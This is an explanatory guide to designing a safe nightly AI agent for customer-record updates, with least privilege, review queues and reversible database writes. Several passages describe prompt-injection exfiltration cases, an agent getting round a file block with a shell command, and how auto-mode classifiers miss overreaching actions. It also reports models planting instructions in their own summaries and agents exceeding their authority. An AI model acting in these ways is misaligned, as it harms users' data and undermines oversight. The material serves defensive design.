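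When an agent runs short of context space, many systems replace the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. This does not reset the session, because the summary can carry private data and hidden instructions forward. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison describes an OpenAI report that some models in training wrote instructions into these summaries that subverted their own later behaviour.

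A new session discards the context, but memory and saved files can bring the same material back. If Monday's run saves a note about a customer's debts, Tuesday's run starts with private data, and if it saves a hidden instruction, every later run may follow it. Christodorescu and colleagues include an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory among their 11 case studies. Parkinson and colleagues' guarantee depends on the system discarding the context, memory and caches when the session ends.

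Zhang and colleagues propose that one permanent agent store the user's profile while separate, short-lived agents deal with outside services and disappear after each task. The nightly job doesn't need the permanent agent, because the customer database already holds everything that has to last. The job's account can add lines to the run log but cannot read it, so one night's summary cannot influence the next night's run.

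### Emptying the workspace

The owner starts by taking an inventory from inside the environment where the agent runs. Ordinary commands can list the files and environment variables, and the product's menus show the connectors and memory settings.

| Where to look | What a nightly run might find | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Code repositories, old customer exports, configuration files with passwords | Include only files the job reads |
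| Connectors | Chat, shared documents and calendars that belong to the owner | Remove every connector the job does not use |
| Environment variables | Database passwords and service keys | Move them to a broker outside the workspace |
| Memory and caches | Notes from earlier runs, files left by a setup script | Turn memory off and rebuild the environment from a clean copy |
| Logs | Transcripts that include customers' emails | Store them out of the agent's reach and delete them after a set period |

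Owners can easily overlook caches and logs. According to Anthropic's documentation from the first half of 2026, its scheduled runs cached the result of the environment's setup script to avoid running it every time. A password that the script wrote to a file could therefore remain in the cache from one night to the next. Past sessions also stayed in the owner's list after the owner deleted the scheduled task. At 150 emails a night, a month of session transcripts would contain about 3,300 customer messages.

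After removing a stray credential, the owner should replace it, because copies may survive in old logs or in a repository's history. An agent may still be able to read a file that has been hidden from it. Willison describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Antigravity blocked the model from opening a password file that the project had marked as off limits, so the model printed the file with a shell command. If a credential must stay visible, Willison advises tying it to a non-production account with a strict spending limit.

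#### Outbound traffic

The owner then blocks all outbound network traffic except to named hosts, but data can still leak through a host on the list. Willison describes an attack on Claude Cowork in which a hidden instruction supplied the attacker's Anthropic key. The agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account through Anthropic's address, which was on the list. Antigravity's default list included a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests. Researchers registered a lapsed domain that Salesforce still trusted and received data about sales leads. The owner therefore needs to know who can read the data that arrives at each host on the list.

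Permission to read web pages can also be enough to send data out. Anthropic had limited Claude's page-reading tool to addresses that came from the user or a search, but the tool could also follow links on pages it had opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and got Claude to spell out private details by following those links. He obtained a user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic fixed the flaw.

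#### Credential brokers

Some services require a password, which a separate program called a credential broker holds outside the workspace. The agent sends the broker a request without the password. The broker checks that the request is on a list of permitted calls, adds the password, contacts the service and returns the answer with any credentials removed.

A broker prevents the agent from stealing the password, but the agent can still misuse any call the broker permits. Parkinson and colleagues describe an older type of GitHub token that gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the token's owner can access. If a broker held that token and forwarded every request, the agent would keep all that authority without seeing the token. The list of permitted calls therefore has to be as narrow as the write-target specification.

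### Matching an email to a customer record

The grants in the previous section let the agent's account read six columns in all 40,000 customer records, or 240,000 values. Matching an email to a record requires far less. The email address is used to find the record, and the customer number identifies it for the update. The customer's name helps only when somebody writes from an unfamiliar address. The segment matters to the rule that protects key accounts, but the database applies that rule itself. The model may need the current status and date to make sense of a message such as "please push it back a week".

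A lookup tool can return those two values without giving the model access to the table. In this sketch, a program outside the agent's environment starts the session and supplies the email.

```python
def current_customer():
    rows = db.execute(
        "SELECT id, status, follow_up_date FROM customers "
        "WHERE lower(email) = lower(%s)",
        (current_email.sender,)).fetchall()
    if len(rows) != 1:
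        return None              # leave this email for a person
    session.customer_id = rows[0].id
    return rows[0].status, rows[0].follow_up_date
```

The model calls the function with no arguments, so it can look up only the sender. It receives the status and date, while the program keeps the customer number and uses it to apply the model's proposed changes. Across 150 emails, the sessions receive at most 300 values from the database, and an attacker who takes over one session gets two. If the function accepted any address as an argument, the same attacker could submit a list of companies and learn which were customers.

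This design depends on the sender's address being genuine, because a forged address would give the attacker another customer's record. The program should therefore process only messages whose sending domain the mail server has authenticated. It also cannot match emails from addresses that are not in the database, so if 12 of the 150 senders use such an address, a member of staff has 12 emails to match in the morning.

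Zhang and colleagues describe a more flexible filter, the data minimizer, which selects the information each short-lived agent needs for its task. When it withholds something, the agent may ask the user to justify the disclosure, but in an unattended run no user is there to answer. The filter also learns its policy from the results of earlier tasks, so its selections are harder to predict than those of a fixed query.

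### Masked data that still identifies people

A lookup tool suits jobs that deal with one customer at a time. A weekly report covers many customers, so the agent needs a reduced copy of the table. Even if a random code replaces each name, the remaining fields may together identify the customer.

Suppose the copy keeps the postal area, industry and size of each customer. With 200 postal areas, 50 industries and 5 size bands, there are 50,000 possible combinations for 40,000 customers. If the customers were spread at random, about 45 percent would have a unique combination. Anyone who knew that a customer was the only large veterinary practice in its town could find its row and read its status. Real customers cluster in cities and common industries, which lowers the share, but the unusual ones remain easy to pick out.

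Giving the agent totals instead of rows removes most of this risk. In PostgreSQL, the owner can create a view (a saved query that works like a table) that returns those totals, and give the reporting agent access only to that view.

```sql
CREATE VIEW status_report AS
  SELECT industry, status, count(*) AS customers
  FROM customers
  GROUP BY industry, status
  HAVING count(*) >= 10;

GRANT SELECT ON status_report TO report_agent;
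```

The last line of the query leaves out any group with fewer than ten customers. Someone comparing two weekly reports might still work out that a particular customer had changed groups, so the view only reduces the risk.

Free text is harder to mask. A program can blank out bank account numbers because they follow a pattern, but it will probably miss a sentence in an email saying that a customer's director is seriously ill. The nightly agent has to read such emails to do its job. Separate sessions keep this information away from other senders, but the company still has to decide whether it can share the information with the model's provider.

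### When a written record leaks the data

An agent with no email tool or web access can still leak data if outsiders can read what it writes. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) with an agent connected to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. The user owned a public repository and several private ones. An attacker posted an issue containing hidden instructions in the public repository, as anyone with a GitHub account could.

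The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent read the attacker's issue, copied information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request in the public repository. The pull request revealed the user's salary, plans to move to South America and the contents of private projects. Network restrictions that allowed access to GitHub would not have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs used Claude 4 Opus, then a recent model, and the tools worked as designed.

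Invariant Labs recommends limiting the agent to one repository per session. Parkinson and colleagues cite the same attack and note that a token with only read access to the public repository would have prevented it. They add that the user's next task might be to fix a bug, which needs write access, so the owner would have to change the token between tasks.

The customer database has the same weakness if customers can see their own status and follow-up date online. The write-target specification allows very little data to leak this way. Three statuses and 181 dates give 543 combinations, enough to encode one character per write but not two, so leaking a 12-character password would take 12 writes. The run log allows 2,000 characters of free text, more than enough for the whole password, so the company must keep outsiders from reading it.

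A record that only staff can read may also leak when they open it. Willison reports a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's inbox without approval. Opening a message that contained an external image made the user's computer request the image from the attacker's server, and the image's address could contain stolen data. The company can prevent this by displaying the nightly summary as plain text with no images or links.

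### Wrong writes from an empty workspace

Removing every secret from the workspace does not prevent incorrect writes. An agent can choose the wrong status without seeing confidential data, and one with permission to delete records can destroy them without reading them. Meta cautions that the Rule of Two does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and describes it as a supplement to least privilege. OpenAI similarly warns that a hidden instruction can still make an answer wrong even when Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outbound requests, stops it from sending data out.

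Withholding data can even cause mistakes. Suppose two subsidiaries share an accounts department, and the database lists its email address under only one of them. An agent that could see customer names might notice that an email's signature named the other subsidiary. With the lookup tool above, the agent sees only a status and a date, so it can't tell that it is about to update the wrong company.

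## Having a person or a second model review each write

A reviewer who sees the original email beside the proposed change might catch an update to the wrong subsidiary. Supporters of review want this check before every write that matters but disagree about who should make it. National cyber-security agencies want a person to decide, so an unattended agent may prepare a consequential write but not carry it out. Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a programming tool with AI agents, have each built a second model that decides instead of a person.

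### Official guidance on human approval

The fullest official statement of the first view is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to require a person's approval before an agent carries out a high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending outbound network traffic or deleting critical records. To identify other high-impact actions, an organisation rates each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easy it is to reverse.

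System designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and the agencies advise against leaving that decision to the agent. An agent that has misread its task, or that an attacker controls, could classify a harmful action as routine. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a software-update agent broad write access. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Under the guidance, a request to delete logs would stay in quarantine until a person approved it.

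The agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person's approval when the stakes are high. For now, they want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They support their advice with scenarios rather than measurements, so it is good evidence of what officials consider prudent but doesn't show how much harm approval prevents.

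OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, published a 2026 list of ten risks for agentic applications. According to the security company HUMAN Security, OWASP puts two design principles, observability and "least agency", ahead of the risks. Least agency means letting software choose its own actions only where the job needs it. The list's entry on tool misuse covers unsafe actions that an agent has permission to take. For this entry, Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* recommends extra approval for destructive or high-impact actions.

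### Limiting autonomy as well as privilege

Besides limiting what an agent can change (its privilege), the company can limit how much the agent does before anyone else can intervene (its autonomy). It could give two agents identical update rights, but let one write at 2 a.m. and hold the other's changes for review until the morning. Only the first agent could damage live records overnight.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege is insufficient because an agent's permissions can combine with those of agents it influences. An agent with no access to sensitive data may be authorized to approve someone else's access. It may also write a record that a more powerful agent reads and acts on.

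Parisel finds such combinations by measuring how far apart resources are in the organisation. He arranges them in a tree, with the company at depth 0, departments at depth 1 and individual systems below. If the lowest point that two resources share is at depth D, their base distance is 2^−(2D+1). Two tables in the sales department have a base distance of 0.125, while a sales table and a finance table, which share only the company, have one of 0.5. He multiplies the base distance by a factor between 1 and 2 that depends on how sensitive the resources are.

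One agent counts as influencing another if it can either write something the other reads or exchange messages with it, and if the greatest distance between the actions involved reaches a threshold the company has chosen. Suppose a billing agent reads the customer status that the nightly agent writes, and also reads bank details in the finance department. The distance is at least 0.5, or 1.0 if the bank details have the highest sensitivity. With a threshold of 0.5, the nightly agent's "effective autonomy" includes the billing agent's power to issue refunds, even though the nightly agent's own permission list doesn't include refunds.

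Parisel cautions that such a link shows exposure but does not prove that one agent has ever steered the other. The sensitivity factors and the threshold are policy choices, and he demonstrates the method on an illustrative company. The method can help an owner find harmless-looking writes that should require approval, but it can't estimate how often those writes would go wrong.

### Approval when nobody is present

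It is simpler to let the nightly job finish and save its proposals in the staging area than to pause at each consequential write and wait for the owner. A separate program can then apply the proposals that staff approve in the morning. Pausing suits this job badly because the agent's database password expires at 2:45 a.m. and one unanswered question could hold up the remaining emails. The company Nuro already uses overnight runs and morning review for code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its research agents work overnight and return finished pull requests for review by morning.

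For each proposal in the queue, the reviewer should see the customer's name, the old and new values, and the original email. The program should fetch the email directly from the mail server, because an agent that has misread a message will probably also summarise it wrongly. The agent must not be able to fill in the column that records who approved a proposal.

#### Thresholds

Reviewing all 150 emails at two minutes each would take staff five hours, so the owner sets review thresholds by record type and amount. The agent in this example also drafts credit notes for overcharged customers.

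| Proposed change | During the night | In the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted status or date for a standard customer | The program applies it | Staff check a sample |
| Any change to a key account | The program holds it | The account manager decides |
| Status "closed" | The program holds it | A salesperson checks the open orders and decides |
| Credit note of up to $50, while the night's total is no more than $500 | The program issues it | Staff check a sample |
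| Any other credit note | The program holds it | One person decides, or two if it exceeds $1,000 |

Key accounts make up 1 percent of customers, so they would produce one or two held requests a night. If another eight emails led to closures or larger credits, staff would have about ten decisions to make, which would take 20 minutes. The queue also lets the agent prepare closures and key-account changes that its write permissions don't allow it to make.

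The limit on the nightly total matters because an agent can split a large amount into small ones. It could otherwise issue 18 credit notes of $50, a total of $900, with no approval. The limit caps the total at $500 until somebody reviews it.

#### Batches

Staff can save time by approving similar requests together, such as 30 follow-up dates that all move by a week because of a public holiday, but one careless click can then approve 30 mistakes. A fixed program should form the batches and take out anything unusual, such as a date that moves by five months, because an agent that formed the batches could hide a bad request among good ones. The approval should cover only the exact changes on the reviewer's screen, so that nothing can be added to the batch afterwards.

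#### Expiry

Unanswered requests should expire without a write. The agencies likewise recommend that systems fail safe, with the agent stopping and passing uncertain cases to a person. Proposals from a run at 2 a.m. on Saturday wait 55 hours before the office opens at nine on Monday, so a 24-hour expiry would discard them all unread. A deadline at the end of the next working day avoids this. When a request expires, the program should assign the email to a named staff member, or the customer may never get an answer.

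A long wait also makes proposals stale. If a salesperson updates the customer's record on Sunday, approving Saturday's proposal on Monday would overwrite newer information with older. The program can prevent this by saving the record's existing values with each proposal and checking that they haven't changed before it writes.

```sql
UPDATE customers AS c
SET status = p.new_status, follow_up_date = p.new_date
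FROM proposals AS p
WHERE p.id = 8121
  AND p.approved_by IS NOT NULL
  AND p.expires_at > now()
  AND c.id = p.customer_id
  AND c.status = p.old_status
  AND c.follow_up_date IS NOT DISTINCT FROM p.old_date;
```

If the record has changed since the run, the statement updates zero rows and the program returns the request to the queue. The last line also works when both dates are empty. The program writes to key accounts and therefore needs broader rights than the agent, so its password must stay out of the agent's workspace.

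Some products have no queue. If a company's own scheduler starts Claude Code without a user interface, current versions start in manual mode by default. Anthropic says these versions deny every call that needs approval unless a rule or a program supplied by the company approves it. That program could also copy each denied call into the morning queue.

All of this assumes that staff read what they approve, and Anthropic reports that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts.

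### How auto mode reviews an action

People who favour a model reviewer cite that figure to argue that someone who approves nearly everything is a weak safeguard. They add that a model doesn't tire. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that the risks from prompt injection and data theft are far lower with auto mode than with the average human reviewer.

In auto mode, Claude Code allows read-only tools, actions that match a narrow rule set by the user, and edits to files inside the project folder without sending them to the classifier. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. Anthropic supplies more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as irreversibly destroying data, disabling logs or searching for usable credentials. By default, the classifier treats only the project the user is working in as trusted, but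 owners can add their own servers and services.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the results of tool calls because hidden instructions arrive in them. Anthropic also tried a version that receives only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

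In the nightly run, the classifier would receive the saved prompt and a call that sets customer 18,234 to "waiting", but not the email. It could stop an attempt to delete the table, but it couldn't detect that the customer had written "we are ready to go ahead" and should be "active". A person working through the morning queue with the email on screen could catch that mistake.

A separate probe scans material before the agent reads it. If the material looks like an attack, the probe adds a warning for the agent.

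#### Two stages

The classifier first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the classifier rereads the same material, reasons about it and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured each stage on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
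| 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' work | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged. It therefore cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions.

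#### After a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the run.

Retrying also gives an agent more chances to get a forbidden action past the classifier. If the classifier missed 17 percent of attempts independently, the agent would have a 43 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, and a 98 percent chance in 20. Real retries are not independent, because a classifier that recognises an action once will probably recognise it again, but a limit such as Anthropic's (three refusals in a row or 20 in total) still makes sense. In a run with no user interface, nobody can take over when the limit is reached, so Claude Code terminates the process.

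If that happened halfway through the inbox, about 75 customers would have new values and the rest would not. The company's scheduler should therefore raise an alarm when a run terminates, and the program should record which emails it has processed.

### What 52 cases can show

The classifier allowed about nine of the 52 overreaching actions, a miss rate of 17 percent. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The classifier missed a substantial share of real overreach, but the test is too small to show whether it misses one such action in ten or one in four. The 1,000 synthetic leaks give a much narrower interval, about 4 to 7 percent, but Anthropic generated those leaks itself.

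Anthropic's 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. They also come from one company's programming work, where an agent is more likely to delete a branch than to enter the wrong date for a sales call. Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same 52 cases, which may make the results look better than they would on new ones. An owner can't use the test to estimate how many bad writes to expect, because that also depends on how often the agent overreaches.

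In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. A scheduled run leaves even more room for this mistake, because the owner writes the prompt once and isn't there to clarify it.

These figures describe an early version that ran on Sonnet 4.6, and the default classifier is now Sonnet 5. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 89 percent, in a study with paid testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement did not come only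 from learning Apollo's examples. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) is the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts for server administration and software deployment. Each prompt makes clear what the user wants but leaves open which resources the agent may touch, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. Across its runs, the agent took 253 actions that changed something.

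Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because the classifier does not review edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. Among the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues do not think their results contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Their figures show how the early classifier performed when the request was unclear, not how often it failed in ordinary work.

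The gap for file edits was widest in tasks that involved cleaning up old files and resources, where auto mode missed 92.9 percent of unauthorised actions. When the expected command was unavailable, the agent often edited the underlying state file instead, which had the same effect. If a business kept its customer list as a spreadsheet file inside the project folder, the agent could likewise overwrite every row without review.

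Auto mode also relies heavily on what the user's message asks for. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, includes a check in which the researchers told the agent to make particular calls. Auto mode denied some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but allowed all of them when it was in the user's message. Auto mode may therefore allow a careless request from the owner even though it would block the same action if the agent proposed it. Since August, Anthropic has described a category of "hard denies", including sending secrets to outsiders, that the classifier should refuse even if the user asks.

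#### Reviewing the effects of an action

A reviewer that reads only the command can miss what the command does. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to run a project's database migration, a script that changes the structure of a database. Auto mode allowed the command, which is two harmless-looking words, even though the script it runs also deletes three tables.

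Their alternative, Caper, runs the command before a model decides whether to keep the changes. It first takes a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment with no network access. It then executes the command, records which files changed and which connections the command attempted, and sends a short report to a model that has been given the user's task. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason. For the migration, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The model refused, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the legitimate part of the script.

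Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Within Claude Code, 62.7 percent of the tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 6.9 percent with Caper instead. They ran both reviewers on an OpenAI model and used an agent from another developer, so the result is better evidence about the effect of what each reviewer sees than about Anthropic's own classifier.

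The tests also included 102 safe twins, which are tasks with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When Caper's reviewer saw the full conversation but no report of the observed effects, it blocked 61.8 percent of the twins. Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm but left that figure unchanged. When the reviewer saw the observed effects, it blocked 1 percent of the twins. A stricter reviewer that doesn't see these effects mostly blocks more legitimate work.

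A company could apply the idea to its database by running the night's changes inside a transaction, which the database can commit or cancel as a whole. A reviewer told that the agent was about to change 39,600 rows could decide from that number alone. The method works only for effects that stay inside the test environment, because cancelling a transaction cannot unsend an email. Wu and colleagues also did not test attackers who know about Caper and write tools that behave well until the review is over.

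#### Cursor's Auto-review

Cursor's reviewer falls between these designs. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a small model that can open and search files before it decides, so it can read a script that the agent tries to run. It never sees the script's effects, and reading files exposes it to any instructions an attacker has left in them.

Gomes and McPeak, of Cursor, report that the reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines, and that about 7 percent of chats are interrupted at least once. Cursor tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions and on synthetic dangerous cases. It also ran the same case repeatedly, and treated a split such as six approvals and four refusals as a sign that its policy was unclear. Gomes and McPeak don't report how often the reviewer approves actions it should block. Their figures show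 that Auto-review seldom interrupts people, but the same would be true of a reviewer that approved nearly everything.

### How review differs from permission

A reviewer judges whether the owner wanted an action and is sometimes wrong, while a permission gives the same result every time, whatever the owner wanted. For example, a customer might email the company to close their account when the agent's database login isn't permitted to set the status to "closed". The database would reject the change even though the request is genuine, whereas a reviewer who can see the email could approve it. If the agent writes a wrong value to a field it is allowed to change, only a reviewer has a chance of catching the error.

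If the agent tried something outside its specification once a week, a reviewer that missed 17 percent of such attempts would let about nine through in a year. Correctly configured permissions would stop them all.

For this reason, a reviewer should work within the permissions and not be able to extend them. Claude Code, for example, applies the owner's deny rules before its classifier checks an action, and those rules hold even in the mode that skips approval prompts. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) likewise listed minimum permissions and human approval as separate measures in July.

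In one of Anthropic's own incidents, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the attempt. If Claude's account had lacked permission to grant that role, the attempt would have failed even if the classifier had missed it.

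## Making writes reversible

If an agent writes a wrong status to a field it is allowed to change, the error can pass every database check, and a busy reviewer may approve it. Supporters of reversible writes therefore want the company to plan for repairing such errors. If the database keeps every earlier value, the agent can work overnight, and staff can restore the earlier value wherever the new one turns out to be wrong.

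Saving the old value lets someone undo a mistake that nobody foresaw. The company removed "closed" from the agent's permitted statuses because somebody realized the agent might misread a customer who said their office was closed until Monday, but nobody can think of every such misreading in advance. Repair can also take less time than prevention. Reviewing all 150 emails would take five hours, whereas restoring three wrong records would take 15 minutes once somebody has found them.

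*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early version of this argument. It proposed that people judge an agent's action after it happens, because a result is often easier to judge than the code that would produce it. Its software could undo a database change in two ways. In one, a language model wrote a command to reverse the change, which let other people keep using the database but depended on the model writing the command correctly. In the other, the software held the change in an open transaction until the user accepted or cancelled it, which guaranteed the undo but slowed the database. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, the software restricted the agent's access instead.

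### Ways to keep the earlier state

Staging, which the approval queue already uses, also makes undo easy, because the company can discard changes before they reach the live data. Staging can cover messages too. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent's reversible changes in a private copy and its emails and outside requests in an outbox, and releases both only after checking the task as a whole. If the status "waiting" triggers an email to the customer, holding the email in an outbox until morning gives staff time to cancel it along with the status.

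An open transaction is the simplest way to stage database changes, but it works badly for long waits. According to *BranchBench* (2026), databases are designed for short transactions, and one that stays open makes the database keep old versions of rows it would otherwise delete. A run that ended at 2:30 a.m. and waited until 9 a.m. for approval would hold its transaction open for six and a half hours. The table of proposed changes described earlier avoids this problem. So does a database branch, a separate working copy that can share unchanged data with the original. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the database company Neon, agents created 20 times more branches than people and performed 50 times more rollbacks.

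A snapshot records the whole state of the data at one moment, such as just before the run starts. The company can use it to restore the data to that state, but it doesn't show which later changes came from the agent.

Soft deletion marks a record as deleted and hides it, and a separate program permanently deletes it after a set period. The agent needs permission only to set the mark. The hosting company Railway switched to soft deletion after its customer PocketOS lost data.

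Version history saves the old value each time a record changes. It takes little space when the changes are small, and it lets staff repair one record without touching the others.

Backups protect against losing the history itself. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that an agent can delete or overwrite the folder where Git, the standard version-control program, keeps a project's history. Backups therefore belong under a separate account whose credentials the agent cannot reach. Otherwise, an agent with an administrator's password in its workspace could destroy the customer table, its history and every backup in one run.

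### Undoing a single run

To undo one run and nothing else, the company needs to know which changes that run made. In PostgreSQL, a trigger (a function that the database runs automatically after a change) can save the old and new values with a run identifier.

```sql
CREATE TABLE customer_history (
  change_id   bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY,
  run_id      text,
  customer_id bigint,
  old_status  text,  old_date date,
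  new_status  text,  new_date date,
  changed_at  timestamptz DEFAULT now()
);

CREATE FUNCTION keep_old_values() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = public, pg_temp AS $$
BEGIN
  INSERT INTO customer_history (run_id, customer_id,
    old_status, old_date, new_status, new_date)
  VALUES (current_setting('app.run_id', true), OLD.id,
    OLD.status, OLD.follow_up_date,
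    NEW.status, NEW.follow_up_date);
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER keep_old_values AFTER UPDATE ON customers
  FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION keep_old_values();
```

The narrow tool sets `app.run_id` when it connects, so the model never chooses the identifier. The trigger runs with its owner's rights, so the agent's account needs no access to the history table and cannot alter it. To reverse the run of Tuesday 17 November, a program restores each old value only if the record still holds what the agent wrote.

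```sql
UPDATE customers AS c
SET status = h.old_status, follow_up_date = h.old_date
FROM customer_history AS h
WHERE h.run_id = '2026-11-17'
  AND c.id = h.customer_id
  AND c.status = h.new_status
  AND c.follow_up_date IS NOT DISTINCT FROM h.new_date;
```

The statement skips any record that a salesperson has since corrected. This version assumes that each customer wrote once that night. For a customer who wrote twice, the program should reverse the history entries one at a time, newest first.

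*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tests a similar conditional update in SQLite, a small database program. The update restored the old value when only other rows had changed, and left the row alone when somebody had edited that row. The paper reports only two examples of each situation, and nobody edited the data while the undo was running. The tests therefore show that the method works as designed, but not how reliable it would be in a busy office.

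Restoring everything to its earlier state gave worse results because it also erased changes people had made after the agent acted. In eight tests where somebody had edited a file after the agent, restoring the earlier snapshot erased the later edit every time. In another test, an agent created a table and somebody then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly how it was before the agent acted, but it also deleted the person's row.

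Suppose the sales team notices on Thursday evening that Tuesday's 2 a.m. run wrote wrong statuses to 150 records in the customer database. Staff have made 300 changes a day since then, and two more runs have updated 150 records each. Restoring Monday night's backup over the live database would repair the 150 records but discard 900 staff changes and 300 agent updates. If the old values exist only in a backup, staff can load it as a separate copy and take just those 150 records from it.

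The program that performs the undo needs its own account, because the agent's row policy rejects follow-up dates in the past and would block it from restoring a date that has passed since the run. An undo also triggers the same automated actions as any other write. If the agent reopens a closed customer record by mistake and the customer then places an order, restoring "closed" would make the order system cancel that order. The program should leave such records for a person to handle.

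### An experiment with file changes

YoloFS, a filesystem for programming agents, combines staging and snapshots. Zhong and colleagues built it after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files. YoloFS sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary files. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and leaves the original untouched. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, so it can continue working and run tests on them, but it cannot commit them. At the end, the user reviews a list of files that the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and either commits the changes or discards them.

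YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. If the agent sees damage, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version as well, in case going back was a mistake. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access, which is a sensible default for an unattended run.

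To test YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. One such command, a code formatter, rewrote two source files and deleted two documents. In eight tasks, the agent noticed the damage in the list of changes and restored the earlier snapshot without help. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, as when a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it. The original files survived in all 11 tasks because the changes were still waiting for the user. Without YoloFS, Claude Code prevented none of the damage on its own, though in one task it became suspicious and asked the user first.

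The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and 11 tasks are too few to estimate how often agents would catch such damage elsewhere. The three misses are still informative because in each, the damage resembled a change the task might legitimately require. A wrong follow-up date also looks legitimate, so an agent that misread an email would probably see nothing odd in the resulting change.

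Another 112 tasks tested whether YoloFS interfered with routine work such as copying, moving and deleting files. With YoloFS, Claude Code completed 99 percent of them, compared with 98 percent without it, and the average number of questions to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Each task involved a single file operation, so the results are weak evidence about long jobs.

### From files to shared records

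Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, note that Git already lets programmers stage changes, commit them together and roll them back easily. Most other fields have nothing equivalent, and changes there are often visible to everyone immediately. If a salesperson reads a new status a second after the agent writes it and decides not to phone the customer, restoring the old status later doesn't make the call happen.

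Staging the night's updates would prevent this, but the sales team would work from old values while the changes are staged, a problem that a lone programmer rarely faces. A follow-up date of today is also of little use if the salesperson sees it tomorrow.

The YoloFS results therefore apply only partly to business data. Holding changes back protects live records just as it protects files, and a summary showing 39,600 changed rows instead of 150 should alert an agent as clearly as a deleted folder does. Zhong and colleagues think their approach may also suit databases, but they tested it only on files. A reasonable compromise for the company is to stage any status change that triggers an email or a payment, and to write the rest directly with version history.

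#### Later work that depends on a bad write

Other programs may also act on a wrong value before anyone corrects it. If a billing program reads a false "active" status and creates an invoice, undoing the agent's run doesn't remove the invoice. Mraz and colleagues propose giving each task an identifier that is passed to every system the task touches, and recording what each task reads as well as what it writes. The company could then undo the agent's run and the billing work that relied on it without undoing unrelated work. They present this as a research direction, and most business software doesn't record reads in enough detail to support it. Until it does, the company can use the list of reactions in its write-target specification to decide which invoices, tasks and reports to check after an undo.

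### How long to keep the old values

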